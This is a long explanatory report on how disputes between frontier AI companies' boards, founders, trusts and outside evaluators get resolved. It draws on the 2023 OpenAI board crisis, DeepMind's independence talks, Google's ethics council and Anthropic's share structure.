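# How deadlock between AI developers' boards and external overseers is resolved

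## What counts as a deadlock, and who can be party to one?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train, use or sell. Their boards of directors check those decisions, and so do external overseers, meaning people or bodies outside the company's management and board, such as a trust, an auditor, an evaluator, an attorney general or a regulator. A disagreement among these parties is a deadlock if none of them can impose its decision under the agreed rules, or if the party with the right to decide gives an order and nobody obeys it.

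In an invented case, a company has finished training a model. An outside evaluator with pre-release access finds that the model gives an amateur real help towards making a biological weapon and that its safeguards are easy to get around. She tells the company not to release it. The chief executive has read the same results, thinks they overstate the danger, and wants to release the model next week because a competitor is about to release one. The board's six directors split three against three.

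### What each party can ordinarily do

The chief executive and the other executives run the company, and the engineers who would put the model online report to them. The executives can therefore order a release unless some rule requires another person's approval. The directors stand above the executives and can forbid the release or replace the chief executive, but only by vote. Three directors out of six can argue, ask for documents and resign, but they cannot give orders to anyone at the company.

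Shareholders choose the directors and do not normally vote on whether to release a product. Venture capital investors in start-ups usually have more power. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), they insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers, and on preferred shares, which often let them veto certain significant corporate actions. Some AI companies add a foundation or trust with a public mission, which typically exerts control by electing directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects a majority of the board.

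An auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures or met a standard, while an evaluator tests what the model can do. Neither can usually halt anything. At most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a decision, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Governments can do more, but only within their own borders and only where a law lets an official issue orders or fines.

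The evaluator in the invented case therefore lacks stop authority, which is the right to halt a training run, a release or the use of a model. Stop authority is a kind of formal authority, meaning authority granted by a law, a charter or a contract. Practical power is the ability to make a decision happen, or to prevent it, whatever the documents say. Formal authority and practical power can belong to different people. OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat stop authority as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. That may be a little harsh on new arrangements, but it is the right way to read a company's description of its own checks.

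### Three ways to get stuck

A tied vote happens inside one body, like the board of six. Companies try to prevent ties by having an odd number of directors or giving the chair a casting vote, but neither method always works. If one of seven directors resigns, falls ill or steps aside because of a conflict of interest, the remaining six can still tie.

A standoff needs two bodies, each with a veto. Suppose the company's rules require both the board and a controlling foundation to approve a release. The board approves the model as it is. The foundation will approve it only after three more months of testing, which the board refuses to pay for. Each body can block the other's plan, but neither can carry out its own. A casting vote can't resolve this, because each body may be unanimous. One of them has to give way, unless the rules already specify whose veto can be overridden.

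The remaining possibility is that the company simply refuses to comply with an overseer who cannot compel it. Suppose an evaluator tells the company not to release a model, and the chief executive releases it anyway. If the evaluator's contract gives her only the right to advise, the company has broken no rule, and it has won unless she can bring in someone with more power, such as the board or a regulator. If the contract gives her the right to halt the release, the company is in breach, but the model stays online until a court, a government or the company's own engineers enforce her decision.

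### What happens while they argue

The default outcome is what happens while a dispute is unresolved. Under ordinary voting rules a motion fails unless a majority supports it, so when the six directors split three to three, the default determines whether the model is released. If company policy requires the board to approve each release, a motion to approve fails and the model is held back. If the policy lets the chief executive release a model unless the board forbids it, the same split defeats a motion to forbid and the model is released.

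The side that the default favours can wait without persuading anyone, because it gets what it wants during each further meeting or commissioned study. To end the dispute, the other side has to concede something or find an ally.

When the default is to wait, delay costs the company money, because it loses customers to competitors and still has to pay for computing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Idle months are expensive for a company with commitments anywhere near that size, so an overseer who can only hold up a release has a strong bargaining position even if she could never win a vote on it. Delay hurts the overseer instead when the default is to proceed, and some of her losses may be permanent. A company can withdraw a model that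 it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them and others have copied them.

Other fields have chosen their defaults deliberately. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. Similarly, a ship in quarantine waits until the check is complete. The objection is that such a rule lets one mistaken person hold up a harmless model, and an objector who isn't hurt by the delay has little reason to relent. A single dispute can also have several defaults. An evaluator who holds up a public release has won less than it appears if employees may still use the model every day and the training of its successor continues.

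### The company law underneath

In an American corporation, the directors manage the business or supervise the executives who do. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting, and can often remove them early, but they have very little power over any particular decision. In the invented case, a majority of shareholders who wanted the release could replace one of the three objecting directors and end the tie. Depending on the company's rules, calling that vote might take days or months, and the default outcome would hold in the meantime.

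Shareholders' voting power can differ from their stake in a company, because a company can issue classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. Founders often keep a class with ten votes a share. A founder who owns a tenth of all the shares, with ten votes each, controls about 53% of the vote if every other share has one. Anthropic plans a more unusual arrangement for its stock market listing, in which a single share will carry 50.1% of the voting power on key corporate matters and the company's seven co-founders will direct that share's vote by majority, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on the draft filing.

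Directors also have fiduciary duties to inform themselves properly before they decide and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who votes for the release because he has a private stake in a customer would breach these duties. But the duties do not resolve an honest tie, because all six directors can study the evaluator's findings with care, act loyally and still disagree.

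At an ordinary company, the three objectors would do best to argue that release could harm the company in the long run through lawsuits, a ruined reputation or a regulator's reaction. They have a stronger basis for objecting at a public benefit corporation, because its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and The Straits Times reports that it warns investors of decisions that may conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term. But the law sets no weights for these interests, so the three directors who favour release can say in good faith that they balanced the same interests and reached the opposite conclusion.

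### When one person holds the votes

A board can stay split only as long as the people who elect it allow. If one person holds most of the votes, they can replace any directors who disagree with them, and the directors know this before they meet.

Meta is one such company. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares on 24 April 2026, so Class B makes up 13.5% of the shares and 60.9% of the votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, gives Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, more than 61% of the votes. That is slightly above the April total for all Class B shares, so the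 proposal presumably uses an earlier count or includes some Class A shares, but he has a majority in either case.

Meta's other shareholders can submit proposals, including ones to end the two-class system, but these go to the same weighted vote. Shareholders rejected a slate of outside proposals at the 2026 annual meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*. Meta does not publish separate results for the two classes, so outsiders cannot see directly how holders of ordinary shares voted.

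Elon Musk has tighter control of SpaceX. The company acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the banks handling the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, which it later announced they had done.

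That share of the vote would settle any split on its own, and SpaceX has added two further protections. First, holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect and can remove 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to this in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). Second, Musk can be removed as director, chairman or chief executive only by a majority of the Class B votes, which in practice requires his own approval. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that this provision is uncommon (*Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, Deccan Chronicle). He said the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board afterwards.

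Under the usual arrangement, a board could dismiss a controlling chief executive before he replaces any directors, and the dismissal might have consequences even if he returned. SpaceX appears to have prevented this, although governance experts told Reuters that the full effect depends on the company's founding documents. An internal deadlock can hardly arise at a company like this, but the controlling shareholder can still be at odds with an evaluator, a court or a government, and his votes give him no power in those disputes.

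### What the companies have put in writing

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. These frameworks are a natural place to look for a rule about who prevails in a deadlock. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, and Cohere lowest, at 7%. xAI scored 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

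| Provision in the framework | Highest scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for AI risk | OpenAI 90%, Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine companies 10% or below |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten companies 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Three companies 25%; eight companies 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven companies 0% |
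| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75% | OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25%; Meta and xAI 10% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All twelve companies 0% |

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of the missing provisions already exist in some form elsewhere in the industry. As the bottom row shows, no company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. In the invented case, then, even the evaluator's power to warn the public depends on what she signed.

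These scores cover only published promises, so a company's internal practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that was scored, and Stelling and colleagues note that the new version drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

A high score does not mean that a body can overrule anyone. Anthropic scored 75% for oversight outside the board because it consulted a trust on policy changes and sent the trust its safety reports, but the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision. Across the twelve frameworks, executives typically had final authority, and most of the commitments to pause used phrases such as "may consider".

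OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, share the top score for board oversight, but their policies suggest opposite results if the board ties. Naver gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee, so a tied vote would leave the model unreleased. OpenAI gave the final decision to its leadership and allowed the board to reverse it. Under ordinary voting rules, a board split three to three could not reverse leadership's decision to release a model, so the release would go ahead.

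## How were earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google settled?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal authority than most company boards. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board governed both. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no investor could vote the directors out. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Few people disputed the directors' right to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned, and as a result three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

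### Who voted to remove Altman, and why

The board had six members. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever and the three independents, a majority of four to two, dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board.

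OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job, but gave no example. Journalists reported explanations from anonymous sources. One, published by Bloomberg and repeated by Fortune (2023), was that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to sell AI products and how to limit harm to the public.

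Much of the missing detail came from sworn testimony in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, against the company and Altman went to trial. A jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). This evidence should be read with some care, because Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision and Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits. But the witnesses who worked with Altman agreed on many points, including some who had wanted him back.

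Toner testified that there was no single cause. According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The memo was 52 pages long, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley said in a deposition covered by Piedmont Exedra that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them.

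The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest example of what the directors did not know. Toner and McCauley had no notice of it and found out from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire examined. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", and Toner said she was used to the board's being poorly informed. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed them about it. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter. In Altman's favour, few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become a major product. Even so, a board cannot use its right to forbid a release if it learns of the release afterwards.

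### The safety reviews

Some of the disputed information directly concerned safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. When The New York Times asked about this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had.

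TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that the release in India went ahead before the safety review. The article calls the episode one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, and describes the panel as OpenAI's own, not a joint one.

An account of McCauley's evidence on Sarkari Forms differs. In it, the model is GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, and the complaint is that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had said the model needed no safety review before a launch in India. The account probably combines two episodes, because GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the Bing tests, and Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes the tests in India and the claim about the lawyers separately.

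Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, is the strongest witness on the claim about the lawyers because Altman made it to her. She testified that he told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). McCauley was presumably repeating what she had heard from others, so her evidence adds little independent support.

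Whichever version is right, the panel could review only what the companies brought to it. In the Indian case, one of the two companies that had set up the panel went ahead without waiting for it. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of this by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to run the company in the interim. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon California time. The directors announced the dismissal publicly immediately afterwards.

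Brockman resigned within hours. Three senior researchers left the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team assessing AI risks; and Szymon Sidor. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of other employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

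On Saturday Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that evening that the papers would be ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, mostly to match pay and shares that employees would otherwise lose.

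The directors also looked for a way to end the dispute. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, but that the talks soon failed because of practical obstacles. He recalled that Toner had suggested the merger and that other directors were much keener on it than he was. Toner publicly denied both points.

Murati was trying to bring Altman back. By Sunday the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and his colleagues.

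In a letter published on Monday, the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Early reports counted about 500 signatures from 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023). Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he changed sides to save the company from destruction.

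After Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still made up three of the four directors. No later vote went against them, but the staff refused to obey them.

### The terms of Altman's return

Altman and the directors reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. The new board was to commission an independent review of what had happened. When Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement to staff on 29 November, they added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that the company had not lost any employees.

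Microsoft's part in choosing the new board is disputed. In text messages on the Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. Nadella and Scott rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, in each case because of links to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire later obtained the names from an unredacted copy. Musk's lawyers presented the messages as evidence that Microsoft had real influence over a board on which it had no formal role.

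Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft did lack formal authority, and it did not get everything it wanted. Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky". But Altman was asking whether Microsoft could accept the proposed board while Microsoft was holding jobs open for his whole staff, so its objections would have mattered even if nobody mentioned the jobs. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, one of Nadella's suggestions, joined the board the following March.

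The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for the review. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement was accurate. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving him a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined as a director.

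WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with the testimony about skipped safety reviews. Both could be true if the directors worried less about any particular model than about whether Altman was telling them the truth, as Toner said at the trial. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI released only a summary of the review (OODA Loop, 2024). The directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, also owed their seats to the agreement that had restored Altman, so the finding on safety calls for some caution, although they did publish several findings in the old board's favour.

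### Why formal authority was not enough

OpenAI needed skilled staff, computing power and money to build its next model, and the directors' votes could not secure any of these. The staff could resign. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had put in most of the money, a total of $13 billion by its own count. It also held a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved to Microsoft could have built on that technology.

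The most immediate threat came from the staff. An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up her salary, her colleagues and her shares. Microsoft's offer removed most of those losses, and it grew more attractive with each person who accepted, since the team would stay together. Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's companies also tried to hire OpenAI's people during the crisis, according to the Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…*. Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have gone to Microsoft, but the directors could not safely assume that they were bluffing.

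The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company fell apart, the deal would fall through and the shares might be worth very little. It's impossible to know how many employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many for the money, and how many because refusing would have been conspicuous when nearly everyone else had signed. The venture capital investors backed the staff's demands because they wanted to protect their investments.

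The directors' only threat in response was to let the company fail. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that its destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That position is defensible in principle, because a nonprofit set up to make AI safe for humanity might do better to close than to cause harm. But Microsoft's offer undermined the threat. If the staff moved, they would go on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say.

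Only OpenAI's directors could reappoint Altman or choose new directors without a long legal fight, so he still had to bargain with them. As a result, he returned without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed, and there was a review. In his messages to Microsoft, Altman complained about the terms but said he wanted to save the company.

### Could the board have won?

A rival explanation is that the directors had a winnable case and wasted it. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Governance experts whom Fortune (2023) interviewed that week criticised the Friday afternoon announcement, which left employees no time to absorb the news, and were astonished that the chairman had known nothing about it. WilmerHale's findings on the board's haste also support this explanation.

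Murati's conduct is the best evidence for this view. She was a plausible successor who shared some of the directors' concerns. She had complained about Altman's management, and at the trial she testified that he told different people opposite things and was not always candid with her. Yet the directors told her of their decision the night before they removed him, apparently without making sure that she supported it, and within two days she was working to reverse it. She blamed the way they had handled it for "complete and utter chaos". In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. According to the same report, Toner testified that Murati waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was setting its direction.

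Microsoft was also less committed to Altman than its actions suggest. Nadella wanted OpenAI to keep working. He testified that hiring its staff was not his preferred course, and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors. He asked whether there had been fraud, a security problem or other serious misconduct, and got no clear answer. If the board had shown him Sutskever's memo and presented a successor whom the senior researchers accepted, Microsoft might have stayed neutral. Without Microsoft's offer to hire them, the staff's threat to leave would have been much weaker.

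The directors acted in secret because, as Toner said on a podcast in May 2024, Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had suspected anything. What he achieved within a few hours on the Friday suggests she was right. The directors would also have found it difficult to publish an explanation, since much of the evidence came from executives who still worked for him. A better explanation would not have changed the employees' financial position. Many had pledged their support to Altman by Friday night, before they could have known whether the complaint was justified.

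The board's poor handling of Altman's dismissal probably decided the outcome, but only because the board was already so vulnerable. An ordinary board can survive a clumsy dismissal because most employees can't leave together for somewhere better. OpenAI's directors needed the support of Murati, the leading researchers and Microsoft, none of whom had a vote. To secure that support beforehand, they would have had to reveal their plan to people who might have told Altman.

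### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to gain formal authority from Google, which already held all of it as the company's owner. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million in 2014. As part of the sale, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never disclosed its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to that of a nonprofit, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. The newspaper said a body staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

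DeepMind's founders could threaten to resign, to take researchers with them, or to embarrass Google in public. These were serious threats, since few people could do the same work. But anyone who left would have had to abandon the code, the models and Google's computers, and no outside company held a licence to DeepMind's technology as Microsoft did to OpenAI's. Google could threaten to stop funding DeepMind. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, when its parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. As a charity or an independent company, DeepMind would have had to find that money elsewhere.

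The default outcome also favoured Google. It still owned the laboratory and used its research throughout the talks, and could end them without giving anything up. The founders could only ask for a structure with real powers, because they had already sold. Their position had been strongest before the sale, when other buyers were interested and they could have refused to sign unless the contract specified such a structure.

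In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined laboratory. This gave him a great deal of influence over Google's AI, but he holds it as an executive whom Google can dismiss.

### Google's external ethics council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company, were to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as facial recognition. The council could not block a product, and Google had no duty to follow its advice.

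The dispute at Google was over who sat on its council. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it before it had held a meeting, and told the news site Vox that it was "going back to the drawing board".

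The protesting employees, who had asked for a different council, could threaten Google with bad publicity and trouble among its staff. The council's members could threaten only to resign, which would have led to much the same result. Google could have dropped James and angered conservatives in Washington, or kept her and prolonged the revolt. It closed the council instead, which was easier because no contract, statute or charter protected the council and no part of the business depended on it.

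The roughly 2,000 people who signed made up only about 2% of the workforce of Google's parent company, far below the 97% at OpenAI. Pressure from so small a share of staff can work when the company has little to lose by giving in. In 2018 about 4,000 employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 against a far more valuable cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 of them and kept the contract.

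## Who prevails at Anthropic if its trust, founders and board disagree?

Anthropic's directors answer to two separate bodies, whereas OpenAI's answered to nobody in 2023. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders controls the election of the rest and most other shareholder votes. Dario Amodei, who is the chief executive, a co-founder and a director, manages Anthropic from day to day.

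The founders' voting power is new. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and published its prospectus on 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and a private sale raised a further $26 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share just before the offering, so the new voting rules should be in force.

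### Five classes of share

An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic has separated the two, in a structure the company says has no direct precedent among public companies. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five share classes.

The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats. The share carries no claim on profits and generally no vote on anything else.

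Class F is also a single share, held by Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, and it too has no claim on profits. The first of Anthropic's seven drafts of the prospectus had no founders' share, according to a lawyer's comparison in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic added it later, with no expiry date.

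Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct its 50.1% of the shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The seven together own about 10% of Anthropic. If their stakes are roughly equal, four founders who own about 6% of the company can decide a shareholder vote even if every other shareholder disagrees.

Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It gives them votes on a limited set of matters and no claim on profits. Class N is mainly for strategic business partners. The obvious candidates are Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Class N carries no general vote except where the law requires one, and it generally becomes Class A if the holder sells it to an unrelated party. The public bought Class A, which has one vote a share. Together, the Class A shares carry the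 remaining 49.9% of the general vote.

Suppose 70% of the Class A votes favour a shareholder proposal and 30% oppose it. Four of the seven founders can cast the Class F share against the proposal, which then fails with about 35% of the total vote. If the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shares, according to The Legal 500, and the proposal passes with 70%. Seven people voting yes or no can't tie, so this rule presumably matters only when someone abstains or after a founder has left. The founders keep some influence even when they are split, because they also own Class A shares.

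### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, is a member. Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors. Investors and founders therefore have no published right to choose them, although Anthropic may have privately agreed to further selection rules.

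The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees wanted a new one, they would have to use the Class T share to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would have to win a board vote. This could happen quickly if the trust's existing directors already agreed, but could take much longer if the trustees first had to replace them.

The trust also cannot make a large change to the company by itself. Under Delaware law, charter amendments and mergers normally need approval from the board and then from the shareholders. Either side could therefore block a merger the other wanted, the trust's directors through the board and the founders with their 50.1%.

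The trust does have a right to advance notice of some decisions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the charter Anthropic was using shortly before the offering and reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company had to tell the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. OpenAI's directors had no such warning before ChatGPT launched.

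Three agreements that could change this account were still private when loops wrote in early October. The first is the trust agreement, which governs the trust. The second is a voting agreement, apparently signed by the trust, that may restrict whom it can put on the board. The third is an investors' rights agreement, which may give extra powers to the director whom the preferred shareholders elected. loops thought Anthropic might publish the first two during the listing, but it is unclear whether the company has done so.

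### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. He does not give a voting threshold or a procedure. If he is right, the trust's control of the board lasts only as long as enough of Anthropic's staff accept it.

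Stockholders certainly had some kind of override before the listing. Anthropic has said that sufficiently large supermajorities of them could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called this a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They think it makes sense for Anthropic's investors to have one, because guardians with no financial stake can harm both investors and the mission.

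The pre-offering charter contained no such provision. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way of removing the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The only published figure for the vote needed to change the trust's provisions is old and not very reliable. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power for changes before November 2025. An automated check rated that entry only partly correct, because changes could also pass with majorities of the founders' and preferred shares, and because the 75% excluded some share classes.

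Before the listing, large outside investors could have led an attempt to remove the trust. If the 75% rule still applied and the Class F share counted towards it, nobody could now reach 75% without the founders. The founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 24.9 points from the 49.9 that Class A holds. That is about half of the Class A votes, some of which belong to the founders.

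Mowshowitz's claim suggests a different rule, in which employees vote as a group. The Class E shares would suit this, since they carry votes on only a few matters and have no other value. This is an inference, and the present threshold is unconfirmed. Under such a rule, Anthropic's staff could side with the founders and defeat the overseer by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign.

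### A board split three to three

The pre-offering charter provided for seven directors. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

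According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the company announced Narasimhan's appointment. One of the four resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him as of 7 October, so its directors held a majority for a few weeks at most.

The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors want to hold back a model, and Dario Amodei and the other two directors want to release it, the result depends on how many directors vote, and sometimes on which motion they are voting on.

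| Votes to hold back and to release | Motion to approve the release | Motion to forbid the release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3, with no tie-break | Fails | Fails |
| 3 to 3, and the chief executive breaks the tie | Passes | Fails |
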